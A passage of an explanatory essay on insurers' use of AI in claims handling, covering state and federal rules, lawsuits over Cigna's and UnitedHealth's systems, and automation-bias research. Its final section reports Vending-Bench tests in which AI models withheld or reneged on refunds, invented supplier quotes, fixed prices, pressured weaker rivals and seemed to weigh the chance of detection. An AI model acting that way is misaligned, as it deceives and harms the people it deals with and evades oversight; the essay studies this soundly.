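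Imsirovic also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they could process ten times as much text. If claims handling is similar, an insurer could make an agent less careful by lowering the limit on how much text it can process, without changing the tested model. A rule on deliberation would therefore have to cover that limit as well as the model.

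Colorado has binding rules, but they address unfair discrimination. Its Regulation 10-1-1 applied to life insurers from 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. It requires them to govern and document their use of outside consumer data, and of algorithms that rely on such data, so that they do not discriminate unfairly by race or other protected characteristics. The regulation does not define an adequate investigation of an individual claim, so an agent that treats every group equally could still decide claims without ever calling the surgeon.

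### Human review of health denials

California, Texas, Nebraska and Washington have passed laws on human review when health insurers refuse to cover treatment. A 2023 federal rule covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. All of them concern decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary.

| Rule | Main requirement | What it leaves undefined |
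|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 (2024) | A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field decides medical necessity after considering the patient's records | How long or how independently the clinician must consider them |
| Texas's SB 815 (2025) | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly | When a software summary or recommendation partly makes the decision |
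| Nebraska's LB 77 (2025) | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or changing care | How much a person must contribute |
| Medicare Advantage rule (2023) | The plan considers the individual patient, and a health professional with suitable expertise reviews a refusal | How thorough that review must be |

Suppose software recommends ending a patient's nursing care after 14 days, and a doctor reads the recommendation and agrees. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's agreement means the software was not the only basis for the decision. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. In California, the outcome should depend on whether the doctor considered the patient's own records. None of these laws sets a minimum time for the doctor's review. Evidence would be needed to show whether reviewers in practice do more than approve what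 the software recommends.

California's law comes closest to regulating the software's own procedure. A system must base its output on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and may not rely only on group data. In 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare gave similar guidance, which allowed algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but not to substitute a larger data set for the patient's own history. These rules cover health insurance, not property claims such as a homeowner's burst pipe. They require a system to use the records it has, whereas *Egan* also requires an insurer to look for missing information.

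### Federal action against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump warned states not to regulate AI and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that more states were regulating AI and that Congress had stalled.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance regulation extra protection, because a federal statute does not override it unless that statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override insurance rules expressly, so a general federal law on AI might leave the claims regulations in place or remove them, depending on its wording.

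### A British comparison

Britain gives policyholders more direct ways to enforce claims-handling duties, but with smaller damages. Under the Insurance Act 2015, every insurance contract made since May 2017 has included an implied term that the insurer will pay claims within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate. An insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim does not breach this term merely by withholding payment, but a court may still consider how it handled the claim. This resembles Arizona's position in *Zilisch*, but without punitive damages. The financial regulator's rules also require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, and private individuals can generally sue for losses caused by a breach, a right that Model 900 does not provide.

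### Employer health plans

ERISA's bar on state bad-faith claims over employer health plans rests on two U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the Court held that ERISA barred a Mississippi worker's bad-faith suit over disability benefits under his employer's plan. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), it applied the same reasoning to two Texas patients who said that their plans' refusals to cover recommended care had injured them. Such patients can generally recover the benefits owed and sometimes legal fees, but not compensation for the injury or punitive damages. Federal regulations require these plans to give specific reasons for a denial and to have someone other than the original decision-maker hear an appeal. State laws on human review can apply to insurers that sell policies to employers, but not to plans in which the employer pays the claims itself.

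## AI claims systems in lawsuits and the problem of human review

Insurers have used software to value and deny claims for decades, and several are now defending lawsuits over this use. None of the cases below has ended in a finding that an insurer acted in bad faith by relying on an automated system. Most concern health insurance, where federal law blocks many state bad-faith claims, so judges have addressed that question only indirectly. The court filings still show a good deal about how insurers use these systems and what the people supervising them are supposed to do.

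### Colossus

Many American car insurers adopted a program called Colossus in the 1990s to estimate what injury claims were worth. An adjuster enters the injuries and treatment, and the program suggests a settlement range that includes pain and suffering. Each insurer tunes the program with figures from past settlements. If the insurer leaves out the large settlements, every later recommendation falls, even though each adjuster is using the program as instructed.

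In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation by state regulators into its use of Colossus. The regulators found that the company had tuned the program inconsistently across regions, but did not conclude that it had systematically underpaid claims. Allstate's adjusters still settled the claims themselves. An examiner reading one claim file could easily have missed the problem, because the file would contain a plausible offer from an adjuster and nothing about how the program had been tuned.

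### Refusals in batches at Cigna

Cigna's PXDX system compares a patient's diagnosis code with the treatment code and flags the claim if the two do not match. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were signing off on refusals of flagged claims in large batches without opening patients' files. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) repeats the report's main figures: Cigna used PXDX to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours.

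A doctor can confirm in a second that two codes do not match, so the figure is damaging only if the refusals required medical judgement. Schwarcz argues that they did, because an unusual treatment may be right for a particular patient and the codes cannot show whether it was. The reason for the treatment would be in the patient's records, which the doctors reportedly did not open.

Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the patients' complaint that PXDX is an "algorithm". That dispute has little bearing on the duty to investigate, because a clerk with a printed list of codes could make the same comparison and the refusal would rest on the same two facts.

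The patients' lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of refusing thousands of insurance claims "en masse" without meaningful medical review. They are suing under ERISA and California's unfair competition law. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them amend those claims.

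The judge also ruled that Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Standing is the right to sue over a harm one has personally suffered. Cigna had submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors. Patients cannot see which system handled their claims, so they may have to sue before they can find out, and then lose because the insurer's records show that a different process denied those claims.

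By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. They want to represent everyone whose claims went through the system, which requires the court to certify a class. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California had given them until October 15 to request certification (*Minute Order*, 2026), but in August both sides asked to extend the schedule again (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

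### nH Predict and the promise of a clinician

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar past patients, using variables such as diagnosis, age, living situation and ability to function. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth built it on a database of about six million patients. Humana has used it too.

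Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter recounts that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other Medicare Advantage customers sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, made employees follow it under threat of dismissal, and knew that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. That figure is often quoted as the program's "error rate", but it covers only refusals that someone appealed. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal.

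UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken was injured and that it did not cover his later care, but it denies the allegations about nH Predict. Its position seems to have narrowed during the case. In early 2025 the judge recorded that the company denied any use of the program. A year later it argued that it had not used nH Predict before July 2019 and that the program did not make coverage decisions.

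The lawsuit against UnitedHealth could have ended immediately, because Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came near the final level so that no one could finish. Judge John Tunheim excused them from the requirement in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He had to assume at that point in the lawsuit that their allegations were true, and if they were, further appeals would have been futile. The plaintiffs also alleged that patients had gone without care and that some had died, harms that later payment could not remedy.

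The other obstacle was that Medicare's federal standards for private plans displace any state law on the same subject, including law made by judges. Judge Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims to proceed.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The court need only compare the company's conduct with its own plan documents |
| Breach of the implied covenant of good faith | Continues | Same |
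| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to decide whether the refusals, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide which services the plans should have covered |
| Three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how plans decide claims |

The first two claims survived because UnitedHealthcare told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on the services they receive. If software made the decisions, the company may have broken that promise, and a court can decide whether it did without setting any standard for Medicare plans.

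The ruling did not find bad faith or any other wrongdoing. Judge Tunheim permanently dismissed the bad-faith claim and later clarified that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the plan documents. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court will have decided only who was supposed to make the decisions and who made them, not how carefully anyone must investigate before ending a patient's care. UnitedHealth could also avoid similar claims in future by removing the sentence.

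The ruling suggests another way to impose a duty of procedure outside insurance. A retailer whose terms promise that "our team reviews every refund request" may be in breach if only an AI agent reads them, and the kettle buyer could claim this without any special doctrine. But this protects only customers of companies that make such a promise.

### What the plaintiffs may see

UnitedHealth asked to divide discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of its medical directors when it denied the named plaintiffs' nursing care. Evidence about other patients would follow only if those plaintiffs defeated a motion for summary judgment. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), issued that September by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, rejected the plan. It would save time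 only if UnitedHealth won the first stage. Otherwise the plaintiffs would have to do everything twice, and the parties would argue over which stage each document belonged to.

The broader ruling came on March 9, 2026. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Elkins required the company to hand over, among other things:

- its policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before it says it began using nH Predict;
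- documents on how the program works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors;
- projected savings on post-acute care, including those connected with the purchase of naviHealth;
- records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors who recommend care;
- documents from the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict;
- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

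The incentive records may be the most important. Potter, citing reporting by the news site STAT, writes that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer could hardly meet it while exercising independent judgement. In *Zilisch*, the Arizona Supreme Court let a jury consider similar evidence about State Farm's targets.

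Elkins also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the program may have contributed to the increase, but other policies may have changed in the same period. That is one reason the plaintiffs wanted the earlier documents.

The company did not have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That limit is sensible in a dispute about who made the decisions, but it would be a serious obstacle in a bad-faith case about an AI agent, where the plaintiff might need the agent's instructions to show that the agent never looked for evidence in her favour.

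UnitedHealth could not meet the original deadline, partly because some records went back almost nine years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the plaintiffs accepted the delay in return for more time to prepare their experts' evidence.

### Paying for a review that did not happen

The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for a promised review process and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. This is the plaintiffs' main way of measuring their loss, and it does not require them to show that any refusal was wrong. If doctors' review was worth, for example, $5 a month to each member, a class of 100,000 people, including those who never made a claim, would have lost $6 million a year. The theory resembles Arizona's view that a policyholder buys fair treatment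 as well as benefits, though here the promise is in writing.

Proving the $5 will be difficult. UnitedHealth also wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about their theory since 2023 and had raised the defence too late. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the defence on September 1. That decision lets the company make the argument but does not decide whether it is right.

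As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class, and UnitedHealth opposed certification. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs' certification motion and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because at the September hearing Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts until October 14 and told the parties to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

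### Humana and State Farm

*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, makes similar allegations about Humana's use of nH Predict. In a July 2026 *Order*, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class certification, Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond, and the plaintiffs until April 13 to reply. A decision on certification is therefore unlikely before spring 2027.

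*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, concerns property insurance and an earlier stage of the claims process. The plaintiffs allege that State Farm's software used proxies for race when it flagged claims for fraud investigation. Schwarcz still described this as an allegation in July 2026. If it is true, the software determined which policyholders would face more questions and longer delays but did not itself refuse any claims, so a rule that applied only to the final refusal would not address that harm.

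Such systems are becoming common outside health insurance. Schwarcz cites a 2023 NAIC survey in which 70% of property insurers were using AI or interested in using it, and 88% of car insurers were using it or planning to. Insurers use it to flag fraud, estimate damage from photographs, summarise claim files and draft letters to policyholders.

### Why reviewers tend to agree with the software

Insurers usually defend these systems by pointing to human involvement. Cigna's doctors approved the PXDX refusals, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict replaced its medical directors. Human review is also the usual remedy, and the health insurance laws described earlier depend on a person checking what the software proposes. Schwarcz doubts that this restores independent judgement, because reviewing a recommendation is a different task from starting with the evidence.

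One reason is anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. A doctor with a patient's records should be harder to sway than people guessing about something they know little about, but a projection of 14 days based on millions of patients is also much more persuasive than a spin of a wheel.

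Schwarcz also points to status quo bias. A reviewer who agrees with the software can usually just click, while one who disagrees has to think of reasons, take personal responsibility and often write an explanation. An employer can strengthen this bias by setting targets for the number of reviews or, as the *Lokken* plaintiffs allege, by punishing staff who depart from the projection.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a usually reliable computer that flagged problems. When the computer failed to flag a problem, the students using it noticed 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it.

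Professional training only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These radiologists saw the images, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly did not open the files.

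Human review can also make decisions less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so human reviewers probably lower accuracy in more situations now.

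Lower accuracy is not necessarily worse for policyholders, however. Suppose software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct ones:

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 100 | 60 |
| Invalid claims paid | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 150 |

The review increased total errors by half but reduced wrongful refusals by 40%. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how the law weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. If both count equally, the insurer would have done better to rely on the software alone. The case for review is stronger if a family can lose its home, or a patient months of care, because a claim goes unpaid.

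### Four proxies for a genuine review

A regulator that requires "meaningful" review must be able to recognise it. Schwarcz describes meaningful review as a quality of thought, which no one can observe directly, and considers four measurable substitutes. Each makes it easier to show that a review was bad than that it was good.

Review time is the simplest measure to record. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody considered the individual patient, although Schwarcz notes that even a review this short might technically satisfy a rule that software must not be the sole basis for a refusal. A five-minute minimum would rule out such short reviews, and would have raised Cigna's total review time from 100 hours to 25,000. But a reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else. A fixed minimum also wastes time on claims that fail for an obvious reason and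 may be far too short for a complicated medical history.

Another possible test of human review is whether the reviewer opened the file. The insurer's system can log whether the reviewer opened the surgeon's report, but not whether the reviewer read or understood it. In *Wilson*, Le had Southern's report and still refused the claim with his superior's approval, and no machine had influenced either of them. If software summarises the claim file, the reviewer may also rely on a summary that leaves out the crucial page.

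The override rate, or the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, seems closer to what a regulator wants to know. Suppose reviewers overturn 20 of 1,000 proposed refusals. If the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, 2% is a perfect result. If it made 200, they missed at least 180. A regulator cannot tell from the rate alone whether the software is excellent or the reviewers accept almost everything it recommends. An insurer can also easily manipulate the rate by telling its staff to overturn a few refusals of small claims each week.

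Written reasons used to be harder to fake, because inventing a specific explanation for each claim took almost as long as reviewing it. Generative AI can now quickly write a fluent paragraph that cites the right pages and seems carefully thought out, and the reviewer only has to sign it. Reasons are still worth requiring, because an outsider can use the file to check whether they are true, as the court did with Le's, although this check cannot establish that a person thought of them.

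An insurer could make human review harder to fake by having the reviewer record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. The recommendation then can't influence that decision, so agreement means that two separate assessments reached the same result. This costs more because the reviewer has to work through the whole file, but the insurer could limit the expense by doing it only for large claims and a random sample of the rest. When the reviewer and the software disagree, it would often be sensible to seek more evidence, since giving the reviewer the final word would lose some of the software's advantage.

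Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green proposed another approach, in which an agency would have to produce evidence that its form of oversight is effective before relying on it. An insurer subject to the same rule would have to test whether its reviewers catch wrongful refusals under their normal workload and incentives.

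Even a conscientious reviewer is limited by the evidence the software has collected. In *Egan*, a second person reading the doctors' letters would have found the same conflict in them. The missing step was a call to the surgeon. A reviewer can notice that nobody made the call and send the claim back only if they have the time and authority. For most claims, the investigation will be only as good as the procedure the agent followed before review.

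## Experiments on how AI agents treat the other side

When no procedure is prescribed, some AI agents withhold money from customers and others pay it readily. The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated shop that Andon Labs uses to test AI models. Its customers complain about faulty goods and ask for refunds, much like the buyer of the broken kettle. Vending-Bench tests fairly well whether an agent is willing to pay, but much less well whether it would investigate a disputed claim. Other tests address that second question only indirectly.

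### The vending machine test

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and tries to maximize its final bank balance, which is its score. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers by email. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and a single run can involve many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A competitive version, the Arena, has several agents run machines at the same location.

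Andon Labs has told agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance, and gives them little reason to fear the consequences. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Arena games in which agents could write to a management address. Every message got the same automated reply, that someone might or might not act on the report, and nobody ever did.

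An insurer that refuses a valid claim risks some liability, even if policyholders rarely sue it. An agent in Vending-Bench apparently loses nothing by ignoring a $3.50 refund, so the test shows what a model does when it faces no penalty for refusing.

### Who paid refunds

Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to send it. According to the website Claude World, the model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

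Andon Labs later ran the next version, Opus 4.7, against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid all of them. In the summer, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 paid about 1.3% of what its competitor did, though this is a fair comparison only if the two received similar complaints.

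The models that withheld refunds also lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' tests:

| Model | Customer refunds | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised one and withheld it | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid none | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all | None found |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 over six games | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 over six games | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused them | Yes |
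| Grok 4.7 | Refused most | Yes |

The models' written reasoning suggests that some of them never considered whether the customer was right that the goods were faulty. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes another Claude model's view that it could skip a payment because customers "are part of the simulation anyway".

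Le, the examiner in *Wilson*, at least gave medical reasons for his refusal, although no doctor had supplied them. If an adjuster wrote in a claim file that refusing carried no penalty, a policyholder could use the note to show that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing. Applying this to a model assumes that its written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its decision.

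Customers have also gone without promised refunds because an agent was confused. Before the simulated tests of 2026, Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude promised refunds but never sent them, and that it imagined it had a body and offered to meet customers in a blazer and tie. Those customers were no better off than the one Opus 4.6 refused to pay, but the two cases could come out differently under *Anderson* because Opus 4.6 had apparently accepted the request and then chosen to keep the money.

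GPT-5.5's perfect record is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a shop can grant every request without examining any of them. That policy costs little when the product is a $3.50 snack, but an insurer that followed it for $10,000 water-damage claims would pay the invalid ones too. The results measure whether a model is willing to pay, not whether it can tell valid claims from invalid ones.

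### Whether honesty costs money

Opus 4.8's results are the main evidence that better conduct reduces profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still took part in price-fixing, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs also found no instances of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models. But Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

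Most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' prices even after sales stopped. Bargaining may be an exception. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but it also invented competing quotes, so lying could explain part of the difference.

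Other models' results show that an honest agent can do well. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while paying every refund. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in Andon Labs' tests, has the highest average balance of any model, at $15,515.

Smaller differences between models may be due to chance, since each average comes from only five or six runs. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Opus 5 an average of $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, and Opus 4.7 an average of $10,937, plus or minus $1,181. The $245 difference is far smaller than either margin. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5, which is also within Opus 5's margin. In the Arena, Opus 5 suggested fixing prices or agreed to do so in every one of six games. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times but decided against it each time. The solo scores can't show whether this restraint cost Opus 5.5 money, because a solo run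 has no competitors to collude with.

Refunds are also a small expense in this business. GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 comes to about $109 a game, or roughly 1% of the $9,619 it averages when it runs a shop alone. Claims are usually an insurer's largest cost, so an insurer's agent with the same instruction would gain far more by refusing them. A model that pays refunds when they take 1% of its income might behave differently if they took most of it.

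A company could also change how its agent treats people by switching to a cheaper model. GPT-6 Sol earns 93% of what GPT-6 Astra does, and a simulated year costs $104 in fees instead of $810. But GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A regulator who had approved the agent with Astra would need to review it again after the switch, even if its instructions stayed the same.

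### Bargaining with suppliers and weaker rivals

In one run, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a list of prices and claimed that its previous distributor had charged them for months. It had bought from that distributor for about three weeks, and it produced the list by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The competing supplier matched the false price, which lowered its cost by 35 cents a can, or 26%.

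This is the same conduct as inventing the $140 quote in the office-chair example, and even the minimal duty of honesty between negotiators forbids it. The supplier would have trouble discovering it because only the agent's records contain the true price.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can process at one time) or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the false one. In *Wilson*, the California Supreme Court similarly compared Le's letter with the material he had. The definition excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes wrong prices that an agent gives because it never checked. An insurer's agent could therefore refuse a claim without opening the plumber's report and not be counted as lying.

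Some agents tried to use an advantage over a weaker competitor to control it. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to and offered a rival bulk discounts if the rival followed its retail prices. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and said nothing for a week while both of Kimi's competitors undercut Kimi. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

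These episodes resemble the position of a policyholder who has no other insurer to turn to after a fire. But the dispute is different, because competitors have no right to cheap stock from each other, and Kimi had no claim that Opus 5 was supposed to assess. Also, not every broken promise in these games is a wrong. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, but if a truce was an agreement to keep prices high, breaking it was good for customers.

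The price difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is probably more relevant to claims. If policyholders start using their own agents to argue with insurers, a person with a weaker agent may settle for less on an identical loss. An insurer's duty to investigate reasonably would be the same however well the other side bargains. For example, Le had a duty to consider Southern's report whether or not Wilson's attorney insisted on it.

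### Whether agents look for missing evidence

In *Egan*, Mutual's adjusters failed to call the surgeon. Vending-Bench was not designed to detect that kind of omission, but its fraudulent suppliers create a similar situation, because an agent could avoid some losses by checking a supplier before paying. Two other tests measure habits that an investigator needs.

An investigator has to recognise what it does not know. The research company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore get 57 right and 37 wrong, and decline to answer six. Opus 4.7's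 hallucination rate was 36%.

The model that refunded every customer was therefore much worse at admitting ignorance than the model that refunded none. Two models cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that an agent's willingness to pay is a poor guide to how it handles uncertainty. An agent that fills a gap in the medical evidence with a confident guess has no reason to call the surgeon. However, the test measures what a model remembers, and an agent that can search for answers might do better.

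An investigator must also be willing to abandon a wrong theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how the same two models played puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a "confident-but-wrong" theory. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it had trouble acting on it. In one game it noticed that the pieces were mirrored, then considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

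Opus 4.7's error resembles the one in *Mariscal*, where the adjuster decided that a heart attack had caused the crash and investigated the wrong question. GPT-5.5's error would be less dangerous to a claimant at first, because an undecided agent has not denied the claim. But the agent could still leave a family waiting for months, as State Farm did in *Zilisch*.

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness in the puzzles themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The skill may not transfer completely to insurance claims. A player with a wrong theory finds out when the next move fails. But so few people appeal that an agent that wrongly denies a claim usually hears nothing more, and its mistake would look like a success unless someone checked it.

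Longer deliberation does not reliably solve the problem either. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 earned more at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". At Max, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window and made it condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot useful information as a result. Fable 5 performed about the same at every setting.

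If Andon Labs is right about the cause, an agent handling a 400-page claim could lose the surgeon's letter while condensing its notes and then reason at length about what was left. Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning would not prevent this and might occasionally make it worse. A better rule would require the agent to return to the original letter before it refuses the claim.

### Instructions and the chance of being caught

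According to TechRepublic, the Manager Coercion Benchmark tested AI models that manage other AI systems, and clearly telling the models not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation across the models tested. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a standard into an agent's instructions. But a ban on coercion is simpler than a duty to look for evidence in the other side's favour, because that duty requires the agent to decide where to look and when to stop.

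In Vending-Bench, the instruction pushes the other way, telling the agent to do whatever it takes. GPT-5.5 still gave refunds while competing at the same task, so the instruction may encourage an agent to refuse them but doesn't force it to. This weakens the argument that such an agent is just playing the game it was given, as an honest person may bluff at Diplomacy. An insurer would learn more from comparing two sets of runs with the same model, one of which adds a sentence requiring refunds for faulty goods.

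The risk of punishment may also influence some models. Before joining one price-fixing scheme, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion and concluded that the rules allowed the scheme. On another occasion, it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought the model usually declined to avoid bad consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

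Fable 5 lied to a supplier and proposed price-fixing, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the misconduct than on how much harm it does. That would be bad for claimants, because a poor investigation is among the hardest kinds of misconduct to detect. An agent that never calls a claimant's surgeon, for example, leaves no false statement for an examiner to find. The evidence is only a few remarks from a few runs, and no one varied the chance of detection to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

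### From a simulated shop to a claims department

Models often recognise that Vending-Bench is a simulation, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. A model may cheat because it believes no real customer will suffer, or behave well because it suspects that researchers are watching. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real operations as reliably as people tell video games from real life. If he is right, a developer can't dismiss the refusals just because they happened in a simulation.

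Anthropic's own test gave a different impression of Opus 5. TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Both findings may be correct, because Anthropic tested the model in standard audit scenarios and Andon Labs tested it in a year of competition for money. An insurer choosing a model would learn more from the test whose incentives most resemble its own.

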